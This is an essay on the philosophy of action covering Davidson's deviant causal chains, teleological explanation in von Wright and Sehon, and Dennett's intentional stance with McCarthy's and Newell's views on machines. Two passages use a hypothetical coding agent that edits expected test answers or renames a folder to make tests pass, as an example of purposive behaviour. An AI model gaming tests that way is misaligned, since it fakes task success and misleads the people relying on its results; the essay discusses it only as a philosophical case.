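In 1963 Davidson hoped that someone would eventually be able to say exactly which conditions make an action intentional. By the time he wrote "Freedom to Act" (1973) he had given up this hope. A natural suggestion is that a movement is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs and desires give him a reason for it and also cause it. His counterexample is a climber who is holding another man on a rope:

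1. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding the other man.
2. He knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold.
3. The fact that he has this wish and this belief so unnerves him that his hands shake.
4. He loses his grip on the rope, and the other man falls.

The wish and the belief are a reason for loosening his hold, and they caused him to loosen it. But he did not choose to loosen it or do so intentionally, so the suggested definition is wrong. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the wish and the belief caused the behavior they were a reason for, but not in the way needed to make it intentional.

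The chain can also go wrong outside the agent's body. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone, intending to kill him. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. This man fired the gun intentionally, unlike the climber, who did nothing intentionally with the rope. But it seems wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally, although he wanted to kill him and his shot caused the death.

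The marksman case has a fairly promising remedy. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require, roughly, that events follow the agent's plan, and the marksman's plan did not involve the pigs. David Armstrong had similarly suggested that the chain of events should match the agent's practical reasoning. The marksman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire a bullet that would enter the victim's body. It is unclear how close the match has to be. If the bullet had bounced off a rock and then hit the victim, some people would say that the marksman killed him intentionally, and others that he was lucky. Davidson was not sure whether this difficulty could be overcome, but he thought that the one raised by the climber's case could not be.

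### Causing an action in the right way

Causalists usually say that the climber's wish and belief did not cause the movement in the right way. They have difficulty saying what the right way is without using the idea of intentional action, which they are trying to define.

Adding a requirement that the climber form an intention to let go is not enough, because the intention might be what unnerves him. Mele proposes that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. But even an ordinary hand movement involves many steps between the intention and the movement, including nerve signals and muscle contractions. We need to know why these steps are acceptable and trembling is not. It doesn't help to say that they are how we carry out our intentions, because that is what we wanted to explain.

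Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and others look instead at whether the movement is sensitive to the agent's circumstances. If the climber had been letting go on purpose, he would have opened his fingers differently on a sticky rope, and he would have changed what he was doing if he had noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. His trembling hands would not have adjusted in either case. This explains the difference well, and it also explains why one twitch can keep a movement from being an action while a long series of nerve signals does not, since the signals normally transmit such adjustments.

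The condition may still be too weak. A scientist might read the climber's intention from a brain scan and open the climber's hand by stimulating the muscles, while watching the rope and making every adjustment the climber would want. The movement would then be sensitive to the climber's circumstances and intention, but it is at least doubtful that the climber would be the one letting go. A causalist could exclude causal chains that run through another person's decisions, but would then have to explain why a device that did the same job, such as an artificial nerve, should not be excluded as well.

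Harry Frankfurt disagrees with Davidson. He thinks a movement is an action because the agent is guiding it while it happens, not because of what came before it. Kieran Setiya puts a similar idea in causal terms, saying that the agent's desire must start his behaviour and then keep guiding it towards what he wants. Alston's man at the refrigerator guides his movements in this way, but the climber isn't guiding anything when his grip fails. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes that we should stop trying to rescue causal theories and base our account of action on control.

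Guidance seems to be the best of these proposals, and it does not obviously require us to give up causation, since a desire that guides a movement presumably affects it. But "guiding" may only be another word for doing something with an aim. Some philosophers have tried to define guidance independently by studying how people control their movements. Wayne Wu argues that attention is missing in deviant cases, while Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie look for a failure in the fine-grained intentions that control particular movements. If they succeed, causalists will be able to explain what the climber lacked without merely saying that he did not act intentionally. Philosophers have not yet agreed on a solution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that rival theories of action may face similar problems.

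Davidson thought the search would fail, and anomalous monism explains why. If we could state, in terms of beliefs and desires, every condition that makes a movement intentional, we would have a law that people always act in a certain way when those conditions hold. His third principle is that there are no strict laws of this kind. He still held that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action, but he gave up trying to say what else is required.

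This leaves both sides with something to explain. The climber had a reason to loosen his hold, and having that reason caused him to loosen it, but it was not the reason for which he did so. The "because" that Davidson asked the anti-causalists to explain therefore can't simply mean "was caused by". He had complained that talk of justification is obscure until someone explains that "because", and an anti-causalist can make the same complaint about "in the right way". But she still has to say what made the poisoner act on one of his motives and not the other, and the climber example does not help her do that.

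## Explanation by purpose after Davidson

Many anti-causalists answered Davidson by looking again at the phrase "in order to", as in "The poisoner gave Charles the poison in order to get him out of the way." This is a teleological explanation, which explains an action by its purpose. Davidson gives such explanations too, but he thinks they are true only if a desire and a belief caused the action. His opponents think we can say which reason someone acted on by stating his purpose, without mentioning causes.

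### Doing what the goal requires

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued against behaviourists, psychologists who tried to explain animal and human behaviour by laws connecting stimuli with responses. Taylor held that behaviour is teleological, or purposive, if it occurs because the goal requires it. For example, a cat goes round a fence because it has to in order to reach a bird. If someone removed a plank, the cat would go through the gap.

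Taylor's account deals with Hempel and Oppenheim's point that an agent may never reach its goal. The cat may not catch the bird, but when it sets off, it is already true that it has to go round the fence to reach the bird. Taylor thought only research could show whether the most basic laws of behaviour have this form. Scientists might instead find that laws about nerves explain everything the cat does.

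The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that whenever the situation requires the cat to go round, the cat and its surroundings are also in a state that we could describe without mentioning the goal. A law about that state would predict the same movement, so observing the cat could not show that the teleological law was the basic one. Taylor's definition also seems to fit a heat-seeking missile that turns north because it must do so to hit an aircraft, though nobody doubts that a mechanism fully explains the turn.

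### Von Wright's practical inference

Georg Henrik von Wright (1916–2003), who succeeded Wittgenstein at Cambridge, thought that explanations of action by purpose do not depend on laws at all. In von Wright's *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) they have a logical form of their own, the practical inference:

1. From now on, A intends to bring about p at time t.
2. From now on, A thinks that he cannot bring about p at t unless he does a by time t′.
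3. Therefore A sets himself to do a by the time he thinks t′ has arrived, unless he forgets or something prevents him.

Suppose A intends to be on the ten o'clock train and thinks he will miss it unless he starts running by five to ten. The schema's conclusion is that he will start running by the time he thinks is five to ten (his watch may be slow), unless he loses track of the time or someone stops him. If we already know that he is running, we can explain why by working back to his intention and belief.

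Mircea Flonta, in his introduction to the Romanian translation, says that von Wright first thought this schema did for history and the social sciences what the covering-law model did for natural science, but later called this an exaggeration. Some actions do not fit the schema. For example, a driver may stop simply because the light has turned red.

Von Wright defended his own version of the logical connection argument, in which the schema's premises are logically connected with the action. His test case was a man who has resolved to kill a tyrant. The man stands in front of the tyrant with a loaded revolver and nothing prevents him from shooting, but he does not shoot. Von Wright thought it would be dogmatic to insist that the man must never have had the intention or must have given it up. He concluded that the inference is binding only after the event. If the man does fire, we can then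 see his firing as what his intention and belief required, but we could not have deduced beforehand that he would fire. *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"* takes the opposite view, that someone who has the opportunity and does not act cannot be said to have the intention.

Neither view seems to rule out causes. If the man could have had the intention without firing, the intention is distinct enough from the firing to cause it. If he could not, this may only be a fact about when we call something an intention, which is how Davidson answered Melden. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) argues that the schema is itself a lawlike causal principle. The schema looks rather like Hempel's premise that any rational agent in a certain situation will do x.

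The schema also leaves Davidson's question open, because either of the poisoner's motives fits it. According to Kietzmann's *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (2022), von Wright set this problem aside in 1971 and later answered that the operative reason is the one that lets us understand the action best. The agent's own account normally settles which reason that is, but other people can reject it if another explanation fits better with the agent's character and the rest of his life.

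In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty and thinks he is doing it to help her, but he really wants to appear generous. Suppose his friends convince him of this. Von Wright says that Adrian then creates a new connection between his action and his reasons, rather than discovering one that already existed. This is hard to accept, because if Adrian admits on Thursday that he acted out of vanity on Monday, he seems to be admitting something that was already true then.

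Kietzmann's better argument is that we decide why someone acted by finding the explanation that best fits what else we know about him, never by looking for causes. Davidson describes interpretation in much the same way. Hatziioannou (1997), in *The Role of Causes in Action Explanations*, similarly concludes that Davidson's causal condition adds no explanatory force. But our evidence for a claim may differ from what makes the claim true. A doctor can diagnose a bacterial infection from a rash without looking for bacteria, but the patient has the infection only if the bacteria are there.

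### Purposes that rest on causal laws

Von Wright distinguished purposive explanations, such as that the man is running in order to catch his train, from explanations that only look purposive, which he called quasi-teleological. ELTE's *Magyarázat és megértés*, a set of Hungarian lecture notes on his book, gives the example of someone whose breathing speeds up in order to keep her blood chemistry in balance. This explanation is correct only if faster breathing helps to keep the balance. The explanation of the man's running would still be correct if he missed the train, or even if the train had left an hour earlier and running could not help.

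Some butterflies look like dead leaves when they fold their wings, and we may say that they have this pattern in order to hide from birds. This explanation is true only if the pattern has made them harder for birds to find and butterflies with it have left more offspring as a result. It can be true even if the butterflies don't want to hide or believe anything about birds.

A heat-seeking missile seems to belong in the same category as the butterfly. It turns towards heat because engineers built it to, and they did so because turning towards heat normally brings a missile to its target. If it follows a flare instead, that doesn't show that it has a mistaken belief, just as a leaf-like butterfly's failure to hide on a white wall doesn't show that the butterfly has one.

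The coding agent is harder to classify. Suppose it changes the expected answers in a file that, unknown to it, the tests no longer read. The change cannot make the tests pass, but we would still say that the agent made it to get them to pass. This does not prove much, since similar changes may have worked in training, and the agent may be repeating them as the missile follows the flare. A better case would be an agent that renames a folder after reading, in a note, the false claim that doing so resets the tests. No law connects renaming folders with passing tests, so we can explain the renaming only by mentioning the note's content.

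By von Wright's criterion, the agent now looks more like the man running for a train that has left. A sceptic can reply that training rewarded the agent for acting on what it reads, and that this is the relevant causal law. The schema also requires the agent to think that renaming the folder is necessary, and the sceptic will deny that it thinks anything. Still, the agent differs from the missile, which could not adopt a new means because of a false report.

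### Wilson and Sehon on "in order to"

The American philosophers George Wilson, in *The Intentionality of Human Action* (1989), and Scott Sehon argue that we cannot analyse "in order to" in terms of causes. *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (Sehon 2008) gives the example of a girl called Josephine, whose friend asks her to play outside. Her father tells her she needs her shoes and they are upstairs, and she runs up to get them. Saying that she went upstairs in order to get her shoes explains what she was trying to achieve. Sehon thinks this answers a different question from what caused her legs to move.

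To find out what someone was trying to achieve, Sehon says, we look for the account of her that makes her as rational as the evidence allows. He relies on two principles:

- Agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, given their circumstances, what they have grounds to believe, and their beliefs and desires.
- Agents have goals that are of value, given the same things.

Without these principles, we could suppose that Josephine went upstairs in order to get to France, if we gave her strange enough beliefs. The requirement of value also stops us from treating a rock as an agent that wants only to obey the laws of physics. The rock would always succeed, but it is not clear why obeying them would be of value to it, and Sehon thinks an agent needs a complex set of goals. Stoutland reports in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* that Sehon excludes wasps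 on similar grounds but includes cats, because being fed or let out is of value from a cat's point of view. The coding agent might choose its means well and still not qualify as an agent by this standard, since it is hard to say what value passing tests has for it.

Sehon also asks what the agent would have done if things had been different. If Josephine had thought her shoes were in the kitchen, she would have gone there. If she had thought she was already wearing them, she would have gone straight outside. By contrast, a man who blushes at an embarrassing story would have blushed whether or not it served any goal of his. Computer scientists now use similar questions to test artificial agents.

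Stoutland describes how counterfactual questions are meant to pick out the reason someone acted on. If an action served two goals, we ask whether the person would still have done it if it had achieved one and damaged the other. Suppose the only poison in the cupboard would have killed Charles painfully. If the poisoner would still have used it, he was trying to get Charles out of the way, but if he would have put it back, he was trying to spare Charles pain. This test seems to answer Davidson without mentioning a cause.

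Each of the poisoner's motives was sufficient on its own, so he could act out of pity but fall back on his other motive if pity gave him no reason to go on. He would then use the painful poison, as would a man who never acted out of pity, so the question does not distinguish them.

Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* discusses a similar case from Megan Fritts, who also uses counterfactuals to identify operative reasons. A woman goes to buy eggs because she is attracted to the farmer who sells them, but she believes she is going because she plans to make omelettes. It seems she would still have gone, for the omelettes, if the farmer had been away. Fritts replies that the omelettes do not actually move her to go, so something besides the farmer's absence would have to change before they did. This may be true of some people, but if her plan to make omelettes is a backup reason, the farmer's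 absence would be enough to make her act on it.

More detailed questions may do better. Suppose the poisoner has two lethal bottles and could find out which is painless by reading the labels for a minute. If he is acting out of pity, he will read them. If he is acting only to get Charles out of the way, he may not bother, even though he pities him. But the natural explanation for this is that his pity has no effect on what he is doing, which sounds like a causal claim.

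### Mele's Martians

The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that someone can have a goal and move in just the way needed to achieve it without acting. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of Sehon's 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his example. Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse his body and use electric jolts to move his muscles as his plan requires. If he showed any sign of changing his mind, they would give him back control. Norm wants his hat and climbing is a good way to get it, so on Sehon's account he seems to be climbing the ladder in order to get it. Mele thinks Norm is not acting, because the Martians are moving his body.

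Sehon replies that Norm is acting. If Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger on the trigger in the same way, we would hold him fully responsible. Sehon also imagines Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Doctors give her an implant that detects when she is about to move it and a computer that makes it move as she planned. He thinks we would treat these movements like her other actions.

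The reviewer answers that we would hold Norm responsible for the shooting only if we already thought it was his action, and denies that Jane is acting when the computer moves her finger. Sehon seems right that Jane is acting, since her device only replaces a damaged nerve. But this is convincing because the device reliably carries her plans to her finger, which is a causal fact.

In another version, the Martians start moving Norm before he has thought of climbing the ladder. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting. Norm would be amazed to find himself walking towards the ladder, which would make no sense if he were going there to get his hat. The reviewer then changes the case so that Norm wants to climb the ladder but also wants to clean the garage, and the Martians take over just before he would have decided to climb. The reviewer expects Sehon to say that Norm is acting here, and asks how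 adding a desire could make such a difference. Sehon could perhaps reply that Norm would still be amazed, because he hadn't yet decided. But amazement is not a reliable sign that someone is not acting. The reviewer gives the example of walking into the kitchen while deep in thought, drawn by the smell of cookies, and being amazed to be there.

### Whether the counterfactuals need causes

Sehon says that facts about Josephine's purpose make it true that she would have gone to the kitchen if she had thought her shoes were there. In his view, these facts do not depend on any more basic kind of fact. Wilson similarly considers it fundamental to agency that people do not even try to do something unless they think it will or might serve an objective they have. Stoutland objects that when we say someone would not have acted without a certain goal, we are already talking about what produced her action.

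Not all counterfactuals are causal. If Socrates had not died, Xanthippe would not have become a widow, but this follows from what "widow" means. The statement about Josephine isn't true by definition, because she has to cross the hall to get to the kitchen, and something has to make her go that way rather than up the stairs.

Capraru's argument is more general. People often do what they have reason to do, and would often have acted differently if they had had reason to. We should expect this if reasons cause actions, but it looks like a huge coincidence if they don't. Carl Ginet, another anti-causalist, holds that the poisoner's reason is the one he intends to satisfy as he acts, whether or not the intention causes anything. Capraru thinks Ginet faces the same problem, because Ginet also has to explain why people so often do what will satisfy their desires.

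Sehon accepts that each action has a causal story. But he thinks these stories have nothing in common that physical science could describe, so we cannot reduce purposes to causes. Capraru replies that physics will probably never give a general description of natural selection either. Biologists conclude from this that natural selection can work through many different physical processes, not that adaptation has no causal explanation.

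It is also useful to separate three claims that Capraru finds in Davidson:

- Basic causalism: the reasons we act on cause our actions.
- Essential causalism: a reason is the one we act on because it causes the action.
- Conceptual causalism: causation is part of what we mean when we say that someone acted for a reason.

According to Capraru, Sehon rejects all three, while Wilson mainly rejects conceptual causalism and suggests that basic causalism may be true. Wilson's position is easier to defend. The counterfactuals about Josephine almost certainly need some causal basis, because what she believes about her shoes has to affect where she goes. But people could correctly say why she went upstairs without making any claim about that causal process.

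### Two explanations of one action

D'Oro thinks the older anti-causalists were mainly interested in claims like Wilson's. Dray and Melden asked what kind of explanation fits our concept of an action, and thought philosophers could answer this by reflection alone. D'Oro describes the later turn to the metaphysics of mind as a move from descriptive to revisionary metaphysics, terms she takes from P. F. Strawson. Descriptive metaphysics sets out the concepts we use, while revisionary metaphysics tries to replace them with better ones. She concludes that to win the debate, causalists must defend their view of what philosophy is for as well as their view of action.

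The debate about simulation theory moved even further from the original question. D'Oro describes an experiment in which children watch a puppet called Maxi go out to play while his mother moves chocolates from a box to a cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box when he comes back, but three-year-olds say he will look in the cupboard. Simulation theorists think the older children are better at imagining themselves in Maxi's place, while their opponents think those children have a better theory of mind. D'Oro doubts that the experiment can settle this disagreement.

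Her argument may well explain why so many philosophers lost interest in Dray and Winch, but Davidson's challenge does not depend on the new questions about mind and matter. We ordinarily distinguish between killing Charles out of pity and killing him to be rid of him, so even someone who only wants to describe our concepts must account for the difference. Capraru takes D'Oro's answer to be that the operative reason is the one that makes most sense of the action, and objects that this would make us far more rational than we are. People who put off important work, for instance, often act on the worse of their reasons.

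In *Action Explanation and Its Presuppositions* (2019), Lilian O'Brien argues that explaining an action by its purpose presupposes a causal claim but is not a kind of causal explanation. Someone who asks why a woman is crossing the road must already assume that she is doing it intentionally, and so that her state of mind is producing her movements in the normal way. The answer "to post a letter" tells him her reason for crossing.

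This describes most everyday questions well, but it is less convincing when we already know all of someone's reasons and want to know which one he acted on. If a jury knows that the poisoner both pitied Charles and wanted him out of the way, it already knows why poisoning Charles might have appealed to him. It still wants to know which motive he acted on, and a causalist will say that this is a question about causes.

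Stoutland defends a compromise on which the two kinds of explanation answer different questions about the same behaviour. If a man jumps from a high window, physics explains why he fell as he did, but not his jumping, because no law of nature mentions jumping out of windows. In the same way, a neuroscientist can explain why a man's arm moved as it did, while the man's reason explains why he gave money to a beggar. Jaegwon Kim argued that one thing cannot have two complete and independent explanations. Stoutland replies that these explanations do not compete, because each explains the behaviour under a different description.

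Stoutland does not rule out that reasons are causes. If a man gave a beggar money because he thought she was poor, and would not have done so otherwise, Stoutland counts this as a causal explanation, though not one that rests on a law. Queloz (2018) similarly proposes that both sides accept that reasons are not causes, but that explanations by reasons are causal in a wide sense. The poisoner's goal of getting Charles out of the way is not an event that causes him to act, but what he does depends on his wanting it. A neuroscientist who traced every signal from his brain to his hand would not thereby explain what the poison was for, but she might find evidence that his pity played no part in his action.

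## Dennett's intentional stance

Causalists and anti-causalists agree that the poisoner has beliefs and desires, but disagree about how these explain what he does. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) started from the more practical question of when it helps to treat something as if it had beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) calls something an "intentional system" if we can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. "Intentional" here has its technical sense of being about something, as beliefs and desires are. People and animals are intentional systems, and so is his main example, a computer that plays chess.

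### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing against the computer and want to predict its reply to your next move. If you have its program, you can follow the instructions yourself and see what move they produce. Dennett calls this the design stance. You need to know what the computer's parts are for, but not what they are made of. The parts may be as large as a routine that tests the consequences of a move or as small as a transistor. You assume that each part works as designed, and your prediction fails if one breaks. We take the same stance when we expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the end of a line, or a bush to grow thicker after heavy pruning.

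We need the physical stance to predict a breakdown. In this stance, we work from the actual state of the object and the laws of nature. This is how we know the computer won't reply if it is unplugged or flooded. In principle we could also predict its chess moves this way, by tracing every electrical signal from the keyboard to the printed reply, but nobody could do this in practice because too many physical details matter.

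By 1971, the best chess programs were so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves by following the code. An opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move, given the rules and the aim of the game, and expecting the computer to make it. The opponent needs no knowledge of circuits or code, but has to assume that the program is good at chess as well as in working order. If the program handles endgames badly, the opponent will predict some of its moves wrongly even though nothing in it has broken.

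The best move also depends on what information the computer has. If it has a record of your weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, it may offer you an exchange that it would not offer a stronger player. The computer must be able to use the information, though. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read has the information in it, but not in a sense that helps us predict what he will do.

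We can change stances whenever we like. Dennett suggests the intentional stance for playing against the computer, the design stance for redesigning it and the physical stance for repairing it.

### Ascribing beliefs and desires

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to use the intentional stance in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
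3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Roughly, a system ought to believe all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. Someone in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but we don't assume he knows it, because he has no use for it. This rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget even important things.

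It also leaves out false beliefs, which need a special explanation made up mostly of true beliefs. A man may falsely believe that there is a snake on the next barstool because he truly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard away. Or he may believe something false because he knows that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. Without such an explanation, we hesitate to ascribe the belief. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they are not. Dennett thinks we would need some explanation to be persuaded that the man really believed they were.

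When we attribute desires to a person, we begin with basic ones, such as the desires for survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. We then add desires for whatever she believes is good for her or is the best means to something else she wants. Strange or harmful desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. In predicting what Davidson's man with the yen for paint would do, we would not attribute the yen to him unless we knew something unusual about him.

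Language allows desires to be much more specific. A diner says he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. If he couldn't speak, it is hard to see what behaviour could show that he wanted exactly this. But language also makes people commit to more than they had in mind. The diner may have wanted only a light lunch, and many dishes would have satisfied him until he had to name one. Having ordered the omelette, he has an interest in getting what he ordered. Dennett warns that such cases tempt us to think of all beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head.

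### One chess position

The following position, in which the computer plays Black and has the next move, shows how the steps work:

- White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on d4, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.
- Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8, a knight on b6, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

Suppose a chess computer is playing Black, and its rook can take the unprotected white knight on d4. To predict its move, we treat the computer as rational and ask what it ought to believe and want. It ought to believe that the knight is unprotected, but also that if its rook leaves the back row, White's rook can go to e8 and give checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. It ought to want to win, or at least not to lose, and to want extra pieces only as a means to that. So we predict that it will leave the knight alone.

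We can't tell from this prediction which move the computer will make. It could advance one of the pawns in front of its king, which would give the king an escape square and make the threat to the knight real. It has several sensible ways to do this, and we would probably need its program to tell which one it will choose. The prediction is still useful, though. Dennett points out that a typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

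The prediction also depends on our assumption that the computer wants to win. Suppose the programmers built it to encourage beginners by losing to them. Its beliefs about the board would be the same, but we should now predict that it will take the knight. We should predict the same of a computer that wants to win but looks only one move ahead, since it sees the free knight but not the checkmate. If the computer takes the knight, we can't tell from that move alone whether it wanted to lose or failed to see what would follow.

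### Why belief and desire go together

The same problem arises with people. In Dennett's example, a man is standing under a tree, which suggests that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It also suggests that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. We could ask him, but his answer helps only if he wants to tell us the truth. We can't use evidence for a belief without assuming a desire, or evidence for a desire without assuming a belief, so we have to ascribe them together. Quine took this circularity as a reason to avoid talk of beliefs and desires in science.

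Dennett replies that the circularity is harmless as long as creatures generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. He thinks natural selection gives us reason to expect this of animals. He imagines visiting a planet whose inhabitants are as unlike us as possible. If they evolved by natural selection, they will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. Once we know what feeds them and what endangers them, we can estimate what they need to know and want, and predict what they will do. Similarly, we expect a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another to go for the cheese, without needing to know whether anyone has trained it.

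For artefacts, designers take the place of natural selection. We can ascribe a desire for checkmate to a chess computer because people built it to play chess, and we can rely on that desire to predict its moves because they built it well.

This answers part of Hempel's objection to Dray. Hempel argued that we can't infer that someone did something from the fact that it was the thing to do. In the fourth step, we make this inference but add the premise that selection or design has produced a system that mostly does what it ought to. We then have grounds to expect the action without a law that connects particular desires with particular acts.

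The assumption that a creature is rational is only roughly true, however. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be something else. We might say it believes the thing is its mother, but Dennett notes that we would put "believes" in scare quotes. When a prediction fails, we usually question what the creature knew or how much it wanted something before we question whether it is rational. If predictions keep failing, we give up the assumption of rationality and return to the design stance, looking for patterns in how the creature responds.

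### From useful ascriptions to real beliefs

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is useful. He wrote that his definition does not require intentional systems to "really have beliefs and desires". Anyone who dislikes saying that a computer has beliefs can call them "belief-analogues" and make exactly the same predictions.

Ten years later Dennett went much further, holding that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. To believe that it is raining is to be a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires consists in having behaviour that is best explained by ascribing them.

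It seems to follow that whether someone has beliefs depends on the observer. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict our behavior, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a simple thermostat's. If having beliefs means that an observer needs to ascribe them, we would have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

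Dennett answers that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the same order with different movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. If the Martians did not see what all these orders have in common, they would miss a real pattern.

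In another example, a human and a Martian hear one side of a telephone call. Mrs Gardner's husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, which includes the car slowing at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

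These examples show that the pattern does not depend on who is looking, but not that having beliefs is nothing more than fitting the pattern. Someone who thinks a belief must be an inner state of a certain kind can agree about the stockbroker and say that the pattern is merely good evidence of such states. Dennett's view also seems to imply that thermostats, and perhaps even lecterns, have beliefs, which has been the usual objection to it.

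Dennett accepts that the pattern is incomplete. Nobody is perfectly rational, and when someone deceives himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what he believes. Two rival interpretations of a person may also predict his behaviour about equally well, and Dennett considers this too an objective fact about the person.

### McCarthy and Newell on machines

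Computer scientists were developing similar ideas at about the same time. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. It can be useful even when we have the whole program. For example, we may be unable to observe the program's current state, or a simulation of it may run a billion times too slowly.

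McCarthy's own heating system shows how such ascriptions can help with repairs by suggesting possible faults. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. One of the controllers was trying to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck.

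He also tried to say what makes an ascription good. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine, when in state s, believes the sentence p. A good B should meet several conditions, including these:

- The beliefs include some obvious consequences of one another and are as consistent as possible.
- They change sensibly as new observations come in.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- No other ascription explains the behaviour equally well with fewer beliefs.

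The last condition ensures that stones, which do nothing, have no beliefs. If several ascriptions are reasonably good, McCarthy says the machine believes p in state s only if B(s, p) holds on all of them. This is more cautious than relying only on the most predictive interpretation.

Allen Newell, another founder of the field, proposed in *The Knowledge Level* (1980) that computers have a "knowledge level" above the level of their programs. His principle of rationality for this level is that if an agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Knowledge is then whatever we can ascribe to the agent so that this principle yields its behaviour. If an agent has several goals, it selects the actions that serve all of them.

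We can apply this to the coding agent that changed its tests. Suppose it knows of three things it could do, which are to repair the program, edit the expected answers, or stop and do nothing. The actions that serve each of three possible goals are:

- Passing the tests: {repair, edit}
- Leaving the test files alone: {repair, stop}
- Saving effort: {edit, stop}

If we assume only the first goal, the principle selects both repairing and editing, so we cannot predict which the agent will do. With the first two goals we predict that it will repair the program, and with the first and third that it will edit the answers. No action serves all three, so an agent with all three goals would also need preferences among them. The agent has the same knowledge in every case, and only the goals we assume change the prediction. In chess we can normally take the goal from the rules, but we cannot tell from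 the instruction to make the tests pass whether the agent also cares about leaving the test files alone.

Newell thought that even complete knowledge of an agent's goals would often fail to determine what it does. He mentions a story in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and her beautiful rival behind the other. The princess knows what is behind each door and signals to him which to open, but we can't work out her choice from what we know about her beliefs and desires. Newell also said that Dennett makes such levels depend on the observer, whereas he took them to be real. Dennett's 1981 account is closer to Newell's view, since it treats the success of the stance as an objective fact.

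### Whether the stance names a cause

The philosopher Stephen Stich, a critic of Dennett, explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that someone who takes the intentional stance towards a system makes only a minimal claim about the mechanism that causes its behaviour, namely that we can predict the behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. So when we say that a chess computer left the knight alone because it wanted to avoid checkmate, it is misleading to read the desire as a cause. Dennett calls beliefs and desires abstracta, meaning things we use in calculations rather than unobserved parts of the machinery. The equator is also an abstractum, since navigators use it to work out where a ship is but it has no effect on the ship.

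Stich repeats Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as you like. Sally runs on a different program that produces the same actions, though her delays and errors may differ from Mary's. We can predict what all three will do by ascribing the same beliefs and desires to them. If Mary takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain, Sally takes one for the same reason, even if no single state of her program corresponds to that thought.

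Davidson could not accept this about Sally, because he required each reason to be a cause. If nothing in Sally corresponds to her belief, there is nothing to be the cause. Dennett thinks human brains probably do contain states that roughly match our beliefs, because he knows of no other way a finite brain could learn so much. But he regards this as a hypothesis about the brain, and he holds that people would still have beliefs if it turned out to be false.

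Unlike Winch, however, Dennett is not an anti-causalist. He says that what people do can depend on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on the countless other ways in which they differ. McCarthy similarly calls a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had its intentions been different. He compares this to two ski instructors discussing whether a skier would have fallen if he had bent his knees. They can settle the question using their shared theory of skiing, even though it doesn't describe the skier's muscles and nerves.

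So an explanation from the intentional stance seems to show what the behaviour depends on, but not which inner state produced it. It is causal in the wide sense that Queloz proposes, but not in Davidson's sense. Newell offers a comparison with Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path between two points. We can use the principle to predict where a ray will go, and it is compatible with causal laws about light, but it does not describe the mechanism that sends the ray that way.

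The poisoner is a harder case for Dennett. If everything the man does fits both of his motives equally well, Dennett would presumably say there is no fact about which one the man acted on. Davidson would say one of them caused the act, even if no one could tell which.

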